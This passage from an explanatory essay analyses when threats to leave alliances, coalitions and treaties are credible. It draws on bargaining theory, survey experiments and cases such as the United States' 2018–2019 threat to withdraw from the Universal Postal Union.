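Nearly two thirds of the threats are refused and then not carried out, even though every party is acting sensibly. Without any penalty for backing down, the partner would refuse every threat and all 100 resolute parties would leave. The small penalty allows 20 of them to get the guarantee and stay, but 80 bluffers get it too.

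Raising the backing-down cost would leave the share of genuine threats at the partner's threshold of 20%, but the partner would concede more often, to 31% of threats if the cost were 0.9. Once the cost is above 1, any party that made the threat would leave after a refusal, so no threat is a bluff and the partner always concedes. Leaders in Fearon's 1997 model can avoid bluffing because they choose how large an audience cost to create, but a party that can create only a small cost doesn't have that choice.

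### When both sides bind themselves

The partner can bind itself too, for example by promising its own voters that it will never give the guarantee. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where signing an offer makes it final. The first to sign wins if the other learns of it before signing. If both have already signed incompatible offers, there is no deal.

In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford modelled bargainers who try to commit themselves without being sure of success. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the danger. Two sides will share 10 equally unless one binds itself to a demand for 7, in which case the other accepts 3. Each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and if both succeed, the talks break down and both sides get nothing.

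| One side's average payoff | If the other side tries | If the other side doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| It tries to commit | 4.55 | 5.6 |
| It doesn't try | 4.4 | 5 |

Each side does better by trying to commit itself, whatever the other does. But when both try, the talks break down 9% of the time and each side averages 4.55, less than the 5 each would get if neither tried.

Schelling thought that fear of this outcome might deter people from committing themselves. In the example, it does so only if attempts are fairly likely to succeed. If they succeeded half the time, a side that expected the other to try would get 3.75 on average by trying as well and 4 by holding back. Holding back becomes the better choice once the chance of success exceeds 40%. Both sides may therefore be tempted to use a device that seldom works, because each expects the other's attempt to fail.

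Schelling also lists defences for a party that expects a threat. Before anyone makes the threat, the party can do what the threatener wants to prevent. It can share the potential loss with others. In the running example, if other members promised to fill enough of the gap left by a departure to cut the partner's loss from 10 to below 2, the partner could safely refuse. The party can also make itself hard to reach or seem too stubborn to listen, but this works only before the threatener has committed itself. After that, ignoring the threat leads to the departure.

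If a party has committed itself to leaving unless its partner meets a demand, and the partner refuses, both sides usually want to undo the commitment. The threat has failed, and the party's only remaining reason to leave is its reputation. But the two sides may still fail to cooperate, because different ways of undoing the commitment lead to different deals, and the party that made the threat needs one that protects its reputation.

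Schelling remarked that people and nations have no simple, universal way of making absolute commitments. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study what would happen if they had one. Their main application is smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically and can't be stopped by their creators. In one of their games, a player can hand over a coin or keep it, and a second player can then destroy both players. Ordinarily the first player keeps the coin, because the threat of destruction is empty. If the second player can set up automatic destruction in advance, the first player hands over the coin.

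Such commitments can also depend on each other, and whoever commits first generally has the advantage. Landis and Schwartzbach use the example of the secret letters in which British prime ministers tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate might deter an attack if the enemy knew about it. But suppose the enemy could read the letter and had already committed itself to attack if the letter ordered retaliation. The order would then cause the attack it was meant to prevent.

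### Do audiences punish leaders who back down?

Audience costs can make a threat credible only if voters punish leaders who back down and other governments expect that punishment. Michael Tomz tested the first condition in survey experiments published in 2007. He described to Americans an invented crisis in which one country invaded another. Some read that the president threatened to send troops and then didn't, while others read that the president stayed out from the start. More people disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, although the United States stayed out in both versions.

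This effect is harder to find in real crises. Snyder and Borghard looked for it in crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence. They give four reasons. Leaders usually avoid threats that leave them no way out. Voters care more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Voters also care about their country's honour whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat. And authoritarian governments threatened by democracies don't think about audience costs in the way the theory requires. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found no evidence of audience costs in a dozen crises between great powers, according to the overview *Audience cost*.

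A defender of the theory can reply that if audience costs work, leaders will rarely back down, so historians will rarely see voters punish them. That could explain the missing punishments, but not why leaders would avoid committing themselves clearly or why their opponents would pay so little attention to the audience.

Walentek and colleagues ran a statistical test, using the threatening state's level of democracy as a stand-in for audience costs. Among 264 threats that ended without sanctions, either because the target gave way or because the threatening state dropped the matter, those made by more democratic states were not significantly more likely to succeed. When the researchers added cases in which states had imposed sanctions, they found that threats did better relative to imposed sanctions as the level of democracy rose. Threats succeeded more often than imposed sanctions above a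 democracy score of about 6 out of 10.

This gives audience costs only modest support. Democracy is a rough measure of them, since an autocrat may also fear punishment from the ruling elite. The first test also leaves out threats that the target resisted and the threatening state carried out, so it doesn't measure how well threats work overall. The target's expected losses had a much clearer effect. Each step on a scale from minor to major to severe multiplied the odds of success by about four to six.

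Governments also take some private threats seriously. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* describes a case in which Germany told Russia its position privately and in noncommittal language. German leaders had not staked their reputations at home, and the message had no explicit cost, so neither tied hands nor sunk costs can explain why Russia would take it seriously. A private threat can still be risky, because it may damage relations or lead the other side to prepare. Walentek and colleagues found that threats of sanctions did better, relative to imposed sanctions, between states with close alliance ties, which members of a coalition usually have. They suggest that private diplomacy may be one reason.

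A more demanding audience may not help a party. In Özyurt's (2014) bargaining model, a greater ability to create audience costs can weaken a state's position.

### Threats that would ruin both sides

Schelling observed that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Some threats to leave work the same way. Leaving would hurt the threatener more than any ordinary penalty for backing down, but the partner can't be sure that the threatener will be sensible.

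Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, tested such threats in an experiment. One of their examples is a coalition government whose members disagree about a policy. The old policy normally stays in place, but one member can "go nuclear" by ending the coalition.

An online experiment assigned 742 people to groups and gave pairs of them a minute to divide 100 tokens by exchanging offers. If a pair failed to agree, each player got a fixed fallback payment of 30 to 60 tokens. In some groups, one player could respond to a failed negotiation by cutting the other's payment to zero and their own to 9. In others, that player had to switch this option on first, and doing so during the talks warned the other player. Players faced a new partner in each round and couldn't build a reputation with one another, so a purely selfish player would never have used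 the option.

About 85% of players who had the option never used it, and more than 97% of negotiations ended without it. Players were more likely to use it when their own fallback was low and the other player's was high, which meant they had less to lose and could do more damage. In most situations, players expected the option to be used more often than it was.

The option led to bad agreements. In some rounds the fallbacks added up to more than 100, so the pair would have earned more by not agreeing. Agreement in these rounds rose by 10 percentage points when the option was always available, and by 24 points when the player had to switch it on. Agreement did not become more common in rounds where it would have benefited the pair. Heinicke and colleagues found that pairs without the option captured 84% of the difference between the better and worse outcomes (agreement or no agreement). Pairs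 captured 57% when the option was always available and 53% when the player had to switch it on.

Players with the option got somewhat better terms when they reached an agreement. But they lost these gains through bad agreements and by sometimes using the option, so on average they earned no more than players without it. When the option was always available, their partners lost an average of 2.5 tokens. Players tended to switch it on after receiving low offers, and the other player's offers then rose in the short run by about 8 tokens. Overall, switching it on left players better off in only two of the 11 combinations of fallbacks.

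Of the players who used the option, 29% told Heinicke and colleagues that they did so in retaliation, 26% out of curiosity and 22% out of anger. Players earned only about $7 on average and could communicate only through their offers. A government deciding whether to leave an alliance has much more to lose and more time to calm down, so its partners have less reason to fear that it will act out of anger or curiosity.

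## Will the guarantee hold, and will the threatener then stay?

A partner can do better by refusing a member's demand even when it is certain that the member will then leave. In the running example, the partner concedes because it would rather lose 2 than 10, but that comparison assumes the concession settles the dispute. The threatener, for its part, gains nothing by staying in return for a guarantee that its partner then breaks.

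### When one concession leads to another

Suppose the threatener makes the same demand every year, meeting it reduces the partner's payoff by 2 each time, and the partner discounts future losses by a factor of 0.9 a year. If the partner always concedes, it loses 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + ... = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. It should refuse the first demand, because it would lose only 10 even if the threatener were certain to leave. Conceding once and refusing the next year would be worse, since the partner would then lose 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.

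The partner usually can't be sure that the threatener will demand more. Let *r* be the chance that each concession leads to another demand a year later. A partner that always concedes then loses 2/(1 − 0.9*r*) on average, and it should concede only if this is less than its expected loss from refusing.

| Chance of another demand, *r* | Average loss from conceding | Concede if the chance of departure is above |
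|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 36% |
| 80% | 7.1 | 71% |
| 100% | 20 | never |

This doubt hurts the threatener too. A resolute party would have stayed for the guarantee and got 6, but if it can't convince its partner that it will stop asking for more, it leaves and gets 5. Britain's partners had some reason for such doubts, because no British prime minister could promise that a successor would be satisfied. They conceded to Wilson in 1975, faced Thatcher's complaints by 1979 and negotiated again with Cameron in 2016.

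Blackmailers have the same problem, as *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions* points out, because a victim who expects them to return won't pay the first time. The paper cautiously suggests that the law could exploit this by keeping the penalty for a repeated threat low. Victims would then expect more demands and refuse the first.

The threatener might also take what it is given and leave anyway. Shavell and Spier (1996), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, study a threatener that can't commit to acting if the victim refuses to pay, or to holding back if the victim pays. It can carry out its threat only once, as with leaving for good. The victim pays nothing if carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener. If carrying it out would benefit the threatener, a payment already made gives it no reason to hold back, but the prospect of further payments might.

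Suppose the partner pays a resolute party 2 in cash. The party would then have 7 if it left (5 + 2) and 6 if it stayed (4 + 2), so it would leave. If the partner instead pays 0.2 a year for as long as the party stays, the payments are still worth 2 in total, but a party that left after the first one would have only 5.2, so it stays. This works only if the payments have no fixed end. If both sides knew which payment was the last, the party would leave on receiving it, so the partner wouldn't make it. The party would then leave after the payment before that, and by the same reasoning the partner would never pay anything.

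Many guarantees already work like the yearly payments. A defence treaty, for example, protects a state only while it remains an ally. But if the two sides have to negotiate each payment separately, the threatener can ask for more every year. An agreed formula avoids this. The rebate that Thatcher won in 1984 was a percentage, so Britain didn't have to win it again each year.

### What a doubtful guarantee is worth

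If the partner honours the guarantee with probability *h*, a threatener that stays gets 6 with probability *h* and 4 otherwise, or 4 + 2*h* on average. A resolute party, whose outside option is 5, therefore stays only if *h* is more than one half. A bluffer, whose outside option is 3, stays whatever *h* is, so a guarantee with *h* of one half or less keeps only members that would have stayed without it.

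This calculation assumes that the threatener can't leave later for the same 5. If it can, it risks little by accepting. A member whose partner stops paying a rebate will notice within a year and may still have an alternative. But a state may not find out whether an ally will defend it until an enemy attacks, when it is too late to look for another ally. Relying on a guarantee can also make its failure more damaging. If a state reduced its own forces because of the guarantee, and a broken promise left it with 2 instead of 4, *h* would have to be more than three quarters.

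The partner can raise *h* in several ways. Having a legislature ratify the promise makes breaking it more embarrassing for a later government. The American treaty with South Korea went through the Senate, but the 1994 Agreed Framework, a nuclear deal with North Korea, did not. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), lists alliance treaties and troops abroad among the costly signals of what a state would fight for. Troops stationed in an ally's country would probably be fighting from the start, which makes it harder for their government to stay out. If the government withdraws them, the ally at least gets some warning.

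A deposit can compensate the threatener if the guarantee fails. Suppose the partner leaves something worth 1 with a third party, which must give it to the threatener if the partner breaks its promise. The threatener would then end with at least 5, as much as it would get by leaving. But this works only if the third party is independent. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) describes an August 2023 deal in which Iran agreed to release five American detainees and the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue. Banks in South Korea transferred the money to Qatar, which was to oversee its release, and Iran freed the detainees. Before Iran could use any of the money, Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel. The United States then pressed Qatar to freeze the money again.

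An automatic trigger, such as a rule that compensation is due if a payment is late, removes the need for a new political decision. An outside enforcer can also help. Barbara Walter has argued that third parties can end civil wars by guaranteeing both sides' security. But states usually have no such enforcer above them.

A firmer guarantee may also burden the partner more, because it leaves the partner less freedom to change its mind. If the partner would lose 4 instead of 2 by giving a reliable guarantee, it should concede only if it thinks the chance of departure is above 40%.

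### When bargaining power shifts

Sometimes a promise isn't believable because the party making it will soon be able to get more. Fearon argues that a state that is growing stronger can't commit itself to moderate demands, because it will later be able to make its rival accept larger ones. The rival may therefore attack now to avoid those peace terms, even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it later. In this argument both states understand each other's motives perfectly, so better information wouldn't prevent the attack.

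Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large the shift has to be. Suppose two states share benefits of 10 a year, worth 100 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. A war would destroy a fifth of this and give the remaining 80 to the winner. The stronger state has a 70% chance of winning today, so it expects 56 from a war. Next year its chance will fall to 30%, and its rival will then expect 56.

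The rival can offer all of this year's 10. From next year, it can't credibly promise to keep less than the 56 it could get by fighting. That leaves 44 for the stronger state, worth 39.6 today, which brings the whole offer to 49.6, so the stronger state attacks. If the stronger state's chance of winning were going to fall only to 50%, the rival could credibly offer 64 and they would avoid a war. Powell finds that, in general, bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which in this example is the 20 that a war would destroy.

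A member may also leave a coalition to take a good outside offer before it expires. Suppose a member and its partner share benefits of 1 a year, worth 10 in total when each year's delay reduces their value by 10%. Another alliance has made the member an offer worth 7 that expires next year. After that, the two would split their benefits equally, and the member's share would be worth 5. Even if the partner gives the member all of this year's benefits, staying is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the member leaves for 7, although the two had 10 to share. If the outside offer fell only to 6.8 next year, the partner would have to match it then, so it could keep the member by giving it 0.88 this year.

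A concession can itself shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to demand more, according to Fearon, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. Powell shows that states can avoid war in such cases if each concession shifts power only a little. The danger comes when the thing conceded is hard to divide, such as a mountain pass. In a coalition, a partner might therefore prefer to give a member money rather than a veto, which the member could use to support its next demand.

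The party that receives the benefit can lose power too, as Canadian opponents of the 1988 trade agreement feared. After Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, its sugar industry came to depend on American importers. Pauly notes that the United States used this dependence in the renewal talks to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

### Why strength can make a promise less believable

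Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that military power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a state that could easily win a war could also make new demands later. In their view, a strong state can make up for this with a reputation for restraint, meaning a record of keeping to its settlements and making no further demands.

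They tested this in an online survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. Some read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Each also read either that China had kept to an earlier settlement with Vietnam over other islands or that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand, and how likely if it conceded.

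On five-point scales, Chinese superiority raised the credibility of the threat by about 0.40 points and lowered the credibility of the assurance by about 0.18. A record of restraint raised the credibility of the assurance by 0.34, had no detectable effect on that of the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

Power still helped China on balance, because respondents were less willing to resist when China was stronger. Cebul and colleagues suggest that this might change if the threat were already more credible. Their typical respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra strength could still make a difference. The survey didn't test this, and members of the public answering questions about an imaginary crisis may not reason as governments do.

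Pauly calls the trade-off the "assurance dilemma" and gives several reasons why a state might expect punishment even after it complies. The other side may have attached several demands to the same sanctions, so meeting one brings no relief. It may have allies or a legislature that would keep punishing the state. A concession may also reveal something that leads to new demands, as when a government admits to a secret weapons programme. Pauly recommends tying each punishment to a single demand, keeping potential spoilers out of the decision, and telling the target how much the threatener already knows.

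His evidence comes from attempts to stop the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein came to believe that nothing Iraq did would end the sanctions against it. He told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Libya's Muammar Qaddafi feared that the United States and Britain would disarm him and then attack. The 2003 invasion of Iraq increased this fear, and he gave up his programme that year only after the two governments had worked hard to reassure him. In 2011, their air power helped rebels overthrow him.

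These cases support Pauly's view that severe threats are not enough, but this evidence depends on his reading of what leaders believed, and the Libyan records are thin. Iran is a partial exception, since it scaled back its weapons programme in 2003 under a severe American threat even though nobody had tried to reassure it. Kydd and McManus also give assurances a narrower role in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*. In their model, threats are widely useful because they can win better terms, while assurances matter only when there would otherwise be a war.

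### How far this applies to leaving

A good outside option works somewhat like a strong army, making a member's threat to leave more credible but its assurance that it will stay less credible. In the running example, the member would leave after a refusal if its outside option were worth more than 4, and would stay after a concession if it were worth less than 4 + 2*h*. If the guarantee is fully reliable (*h* = 1), the threat and the assurance are both credible when the outside option is worth between 4 and 6. If *h* is one half, the range is only 4 to 5. A doubtful guarantee therefore leaves a member less room to improve its outside option before its partner stops believing that it would stay.

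But the trade-off depends on how the member makes its threat credible. A leader who has publicly pledged to leave unless the country gets a guarantee faces no penalty for staying once it has one. A member with an outside option of 3 would then get 6 by staying and 3 by leaving, so the pledge strengthens the threat without weakening the assurance. Pauly's doctoral thesis, *Stop or I'll shoot, comply and I won't*, also questioned whether strengthening a threat always weakens the assurance.

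Such a pledge can still go wrong if the leader can't control the people it mobilises, as Cameron couldn't in 2016. Some of them may want to leave whatever the terms, and a partner that sees that group gaining influence has less reason to offer a guarantee.

A member can also leave only once, whereas a state can bomb a country again after it complies, or reimpose sanctions, often with little harm to itself. A member that has its guarantee would usually hurt itself by leaving. Its partner therefore has more reason to fear a new demand than to fear that the member will leave anyway, especially since the concession shows how much the partner wants to keep it. Cebul and colleagues suggest that the risk of new demands is greatest when they would resemble the present one, because a concession then reveals more about how the other side would respond to them.

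A member could reassure its partner by giving up its outside option, for instance by ending talks with a rival alliance. But if the partner then broke the guarantee, the member would have no alternative. Each side therefore wants the other to commit first. They can reduce the risk by moving in stages, with the partner sending some of the promised troops each time the member cancels part of its preparations to leave. Moving in stages is harder when the guarantee is a treaty that a legislature must accept or reject as a whole.

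## How do an agreement's rules on leaving and membership change the threat?

A member usually can't leave a treaty immediately. It has to give notice, and it keeps the same rights and duties for months afterwards. The founders of an agreement normally write such rules long before anyone threatens to leave, and the rules affect how believable a later threat will be. The rules may also determine whether the agreement survives a departure, and therefore how much damage a departing member can do.

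### Notice periods

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the default rules for leaving a treaty. A state can leave by following the treaty's exit clause. If there is no such clause, the state needs the other parties' consent unless the parties meant to allow exit or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In those two cases, it must give at least twelve months' notice. A state can generally leave only the treaty as a whole. It remains bound until its notice takes effect and can revoke the notice at any time before then.

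The whole-treaty rule makes it harder to threaten a partial exit. A state that dislikes one clause has to threaten to give up all the others too, and its partners may doubt that it would do so.

Because a state can revoke its notice, giving notice does not commit it to leaving. In the running example, staying without the guarantee is worth 4 to the threatener and leaving is worth 3, so if its partner refused, the threatener could revoke its notice on the last day. A partner that expected this would let the notice period run out, as the United States might have done with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, a day before the withdrawal took effect.

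But notice does change what happens if the threatener does nothing. Once it has given notice, it will leave unless it acts to stay, and a divided government may not manage to do that. Notice is therefore what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. Like a boycott that might end in a departure, it can win a concession if the partner puts the risk of departure above 20%. Revoking notice without winning a concession is also a very public way of backing down.

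Britain came close to leaving the European Union by default in 2019. It had given two years' notice in March 2017, and in December 2018 the EU's court ruled that it could revoke the notice without the other members' consent. The House of Commons voted against leaving without a deal, but it also rejected the deal on offer three times and did not revoke the notice. Britain remained a member past the deadline only because the other members agreed to extensions.

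Both sides can use a notice period to prepare. If the partner finds a substitute for half of what the threatener provides, its loss from a departure falls from 10 to 5. It should then concede only if it thinks the chance of departure is above 40%. The threatener can use the same time to improve its outside option. A long notice period therefore helps whichever side can adapt faster.

### Insurance for the weak, leverage for the strong

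Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes an exit clause as an insurance policy. Because states can't be sure how a treaty will work out, they are willing to promise more if they know they can leave. But the right to leave also gives them leverage later, because they can threaten to use it.

Helfer contrasts leaving a treaty with breaching it. A breach is often secret, and it entitles the other parties to respond, for instance by suspending their own obligations. Leaving is public and, if the state follows the procedure, lawful, so the others can't punish it under the treaty. An exit clause therefore improves a state's outside option and makes its threat to leave more credible. A strict exit clause has a different advantage, since it discourages states from joining if they aren't serious about complying.

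States sometimes leave an institution to press it to change. According to Helfer, the United States did this when it left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s, withdrawing its funding from both. It later rejoined them. When a large enough group leaves, the agreement can also lose much of its value to the members who stay. At the end of the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and the European Communities left the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and joined the new World Trade Organization. Developing countries had to accept all the new obligations or remain in an agreement without the two biggest markets.

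A missing exit clause doesn't always stop a state from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. Both organisations later treated the departures as temporary absences, and the states returned within a few years. Helfer doubts that prohibiting withdrawal is the best way to promote cooperation.

*I am leaving EU* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) models the right to leave a federation or currency union as a "real option", a right to act later whose value depends on how things turn out. In the model, each member's benefits rise and fall at random, and a member can leave if its benefits fall low enough.

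In an invented example, a country loses 1 from membership this year. From next year, membership will bring it either a gain of 2 a year or a loss of 3 a year for ever, with equal chances, and the country values each year's payoffs at 0.9 of the previous year's. Its best choice is to wait a year, then stay if the news is good and leave if it is bad. That is worth 8 on average, compared with 0 for leaving now and −5.5 for staying for good. A threat to leave at once would therefore be empty, even though leaving now is better than staying for good. By the same reasoning, a partner may be able to weaken a threat just by promising to review the terms next year, if the country making the threat thinks the review might go well.

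Huysmans and Crombez also study exit penalties, which the leaver pays to the remaining members. They show that a penalty that varies with circumstances can lead members to leave only when the union is no longer worth keeping for the members as a whole. In the running example, a resolute party with an outside option of 5 gains 1 by leaving, while its partner loses 10. If the leaver had to pay its partner 10, it would leave only if it gained more than 10. Here a penalty of just over 1 would make the threat empty. The Latin Monetary Union, a currency union, adopted an exit penalty in 1885. A state that left had to buy back its silver from the other members' banks, although silver had lost much of its value. No state left until Switzerland did in 1926, and Huysmans and Crombez suggest that the penalty may be the reason.

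Their model assumes that members can't renegotiate the terms of the union, so it can explain when a member would leave but not what the member could gain by threatening to leave.

*Insuring the weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans) argues that founders include exit clauses because weak states demand them when they expect others to outvote them. Suppose a weak state gains 3 from an organisation's original policies, and a majority could later pass changes that take 8 from it. If the state could never leave, it might end at −5, so it would refuse to join. If it can leave freely, the majority has to stop at 3 or lose a member. The weak state never needs to threaten to leave, so an exit clause may protect it even if nobody uses the clause. The protection is limited, though, because the majority can still take the full 3.

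The theory predicts that exit clauses should be rarer where every member already has a veto. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, a shorter account by the same three authors, reports that exit clauses appear in 41% of founding treaties that require unanimous decisions, compared with 57% of those with majority voting and one vote per state, and 77% of those with weighted votes, which usually favour powerful states. When governments were designing the International Monetary Fund in 1944, an adviser to the US State Department wrote that the right to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the larger states' use of their votes.

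The percentages alone don't prove the theory. Development banks, for example, often use weighted voting and may want exit clauses anyway, because a departing member has to settle its share of the capital. But the 1944 remark shows that at least one person involved thought about exit this way.

A rich country can also be weak in this sense. If an organisation gives each state one vote, a majority can outvote the United States. In one such organisation, the United States used the exit clause.

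### The Universal Postal Union

The Universal Postal Union (UPU), founded in 1874, sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail. A post office that sends a small packet abroad pays "terminal dues" to the one that delivers it. Developing countries, including China, paid lower rates than rich ones. In *The Trump Guide to Diplomacy*, Peter Navarro, then President Trump's trade adviser, complained that sending a small package to New York cost less from Shanghai than from Chicago (Navarro, 2019). He put the annual loss to the US Postal Service at about $500 million.

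In August 2018, Trump told his administration to seek new rates from the Universal Postal Union (UPU) and to consider "any appropriate actions" if it did not respond promptly. A UPU congress in Addis Ababa two weeks later did not satisfy the United States, and on 17 October the UPU received a letter from Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state. Clivaz read out the substance of the letter the next day (*Statement of UPU Deputy Director General Pascal Clivaz*, 2018). In the passages he read, Pompeo gave one year's notice that the United States would withdraw from the UPU's constitution, and he made no demands.

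In its *Statement from the Press Secretary*, the White House announced that Trump backed a recommendation to adopt "self-declared" rates, which a country sets for itself, by January 2020 at the latest. *United States Remains in the Universal Postal Union* (2020), an account in an international law journal, records that the White House also said it was prepared to rescind the notice if negotiations succeeded. Together, the letter and the statement made a conditional exit threat with a deadline of 17 October 2019.

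The UPU normally revises its rates over a four-year cycle. This time its council fast-tracked the subject eight days after the notice arrived, and chose three proposals in April 2019. By June, enough members had voted to call an extraordinary congress, only the third in the UPU's history.

Meanwhile the United States prepared to leave. Navarro wrote that his team had arranged for international mail, particularly election and military mail, to continue without disruption, and had made these preparations public to show that the threat was serious. Bolen's *Trump Aide Warns of Going It Alone on International Postal Rates* reports him saying that the United States would prefer to set its own rates within the UPU but would set them either way. Leaving would have given the United States much of what it was asking for, which made the threat easier to believe and closer to what Schelling calls a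 warning.

The other members also had reason to worry. GPS Daily's *Global postal agency warns of total disruption if US pulls out* reported a warning from Bishar Hussein, the UPU's director general, that a US departure could make it difficult or impossible to exchange packages with the United States through national post offices. Hussein had an interest in stressing the danger because he wanted the United States to stay, but a country that sold goods to American shoppers by post could hardly ignore it.

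The congress opened in Geneva on 24 September 2019, three weeks before the deadline. Navarro (2019), in *Remarks of Peter Navarro Before the Universal Postal Union Third Extraordinary Congress*, told the delegates that there were "only two acceptable outcomes". The United States preferred to let every country set its own rates immediately, but it would also accept being able to do so itself immediately while the others did so over five years. He then reminded the delegates of his part in their countries' trade talks and defence arrangements with the United States, so they had more to fear than a US exit from the UPU.

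Delegates rejected the first proposal that day by 78 votes to 57 in a secret ballot, with nine abstentions. The next day they approved a compromise close to the second by acclamation. UPU's *Second Additional Protocol to the Universal Postal Convention* contains the terms:

| Who | What they got or gave |
|---|---|
| Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letter post in 2018, such as the United States | Could set their own rates for small packets and bulky letters from July 2020, at first up to 70% of the domestic price |
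| Their postal partners | Could set their own rates for mail from those countries in return |
| All other countries | Could set their own rates from 2021, with yearly increases of no more than 15% to 17% until 2025 |
| Developing countries that send very little mail | Could keep paying the old, lower rates |
| Any country that used the early option | Had to pay the UPU 40 million Swiss francs over five years |

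The last item covered postal security and the UPU's long-term liabilities. Navarro asked whether the United States had bought the agreement and answered "I think not", according to Linn's Stamp News. By his figures, the payment was small compared with what the old rates cost the Postal Service.

The United States revoked its notice of withdrawal in a letter dated 10 October, a week before it would have left, according to the UPU's *US officially revokes intent to withdraw from postal union* (2019).

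The result fits the outside option principle. By naming two acceptable outcomes, Navarro told the other members the least that would keep the United States in. They voted down the outcome the United States preferred and adopted something close to the other. The guarantee also supported the assurance that the United States would stay, because it would have its new rights under the UPU's rules only while it remained a member.

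It is harder to say how much the threat achieved. Hussein noted that every congress since 1969 had revised the rates, the UPU's rules already described the current ones as transitional, and countries such as Brazil, Canada and Norway also wanted reform. Some change would probably have come anyway, but the notice seems to have made it faster and more favourable to the United States. *US push will deliver speedier global postal reform* (Emerald Expert Briefings, 2018) forecast this a month after the notice. Much of what is known about the American strategy comes from Navarro, who had an interest in praising it.

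The same administration also gave notice that it would leave UNESCO and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and neither notice led to a renegotiation. In the postal case, the demand was precise and the other members could meet it without losing much. Even China, which expected its dues to almost triple, said the effect would be small because it would also receive more for delivering foreign mail.

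### When the other members might stop too

The UPU would have carried on without the United States, but some agreements would collapse if an important member left. Whether the agreement would survive affects what a member can expect to gain by leaving.

In 1983 Claude d'Aspremont, Alexis Jacquemin, Jean Jaskold Gabszewicz and John Weymark defined two kinds of stability for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices high. A cartel is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. Economists have since applied these definitions to treaties.

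Suppose five countries have agreed to cut pollution. Each country that makes the cuts pays 2.5 and adds 1 to every country's payoff, including its own. If all five make the cuts, each gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A country that leaves stops paying but still benefits from the others' cuts.

| What the others do if one country leaves | Leaver's payoff | Change for the leaver | Total change for the other four |
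|---|---|---|---|
| They carry on | 4 | +1.5 | −4 |
| The agreement lapses | 0 | −2.5 | −10 |

If the agreement's rules keep it in force among the remaining members, a threat to leave is credible, but leaving would do limited damage. If the rules make the agreement lapse, leaving would do much more damage, but the leaver would lose 2.5, so nobody has reason to believe it would go.

A threat can still work under the second rule if the others are unsure whether the member will leave. Suppose it demands a guarantee that would reduce the others' payoffs by 2 in total. If they would carry on without that member, they would lose 4 by its departure, so they should concede only if they think the chance of departure is above 50%. If the agreement would lapse, they would lose 10, and the threshold falls to 20%. If one country could join a rival agreement worth 3 to it, it would gain by leaving, and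 the others would be willing to give up as much as 10 to keep it. An all-or-nothing rule therefore protects the group against threats from members without a good alternative, but leaves it vulnerable to any member that has one.

If the fifth country left, the other four would rather carry on than stop, because each gets 1.5 by carrying on and nothing by stopping. If the fifth country expects this, it will leave. The next country would then leave too, because it would get 3 instead of 1.5. But if one of the last three left, the other two would stop, because carrying on would give them 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 each. The country that left would get nothing instead of 0.5, so all three stay. Three is the only stable size above zero. No member wants to leave, and no outsider wants to join, because an outsider gets 3 from the members' efforts and would get only 1.5 as a fourth member.

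Scott Barrett reached a similar conclusion about real environmental problems in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In his models, a self-enforcing agreement attracts many countries only when it achieves little more than they would achieve separately.

### Minimum participation clauses

A minimum participation clause is meant to make the collapse certain. If the treaty binds nobody unless all five countries belong to it, a country that stays out gets nothing, so all five have reason to join. But the other four could sign a new treaty without the fifth. The clause works only if this would be slow or difficult, for instance because every legislature would have to ratify the new treaty. A threshold of three would work even if a new treaty were easy to sign, because two countries on their own would stop anyway.

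Most clauses that set a minimum number of members apply only when a treaty enters into force. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership later falls below that number, unless its own terms say so. The usual clause therefore gives much more leverage to countries that haven't joined yet than to members that threaten to leave.

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, shows how a country's leverage can depend on whether the treaty needs that country to take effect. The protocol could enter into force only once it had 55 parties, including industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, the others could not reach 55% without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin said this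 would help the treaty's chances, and Russia ratified it that autumn. The treaty was already in force when Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave, and it continued without Canada.

### "I will if you will"

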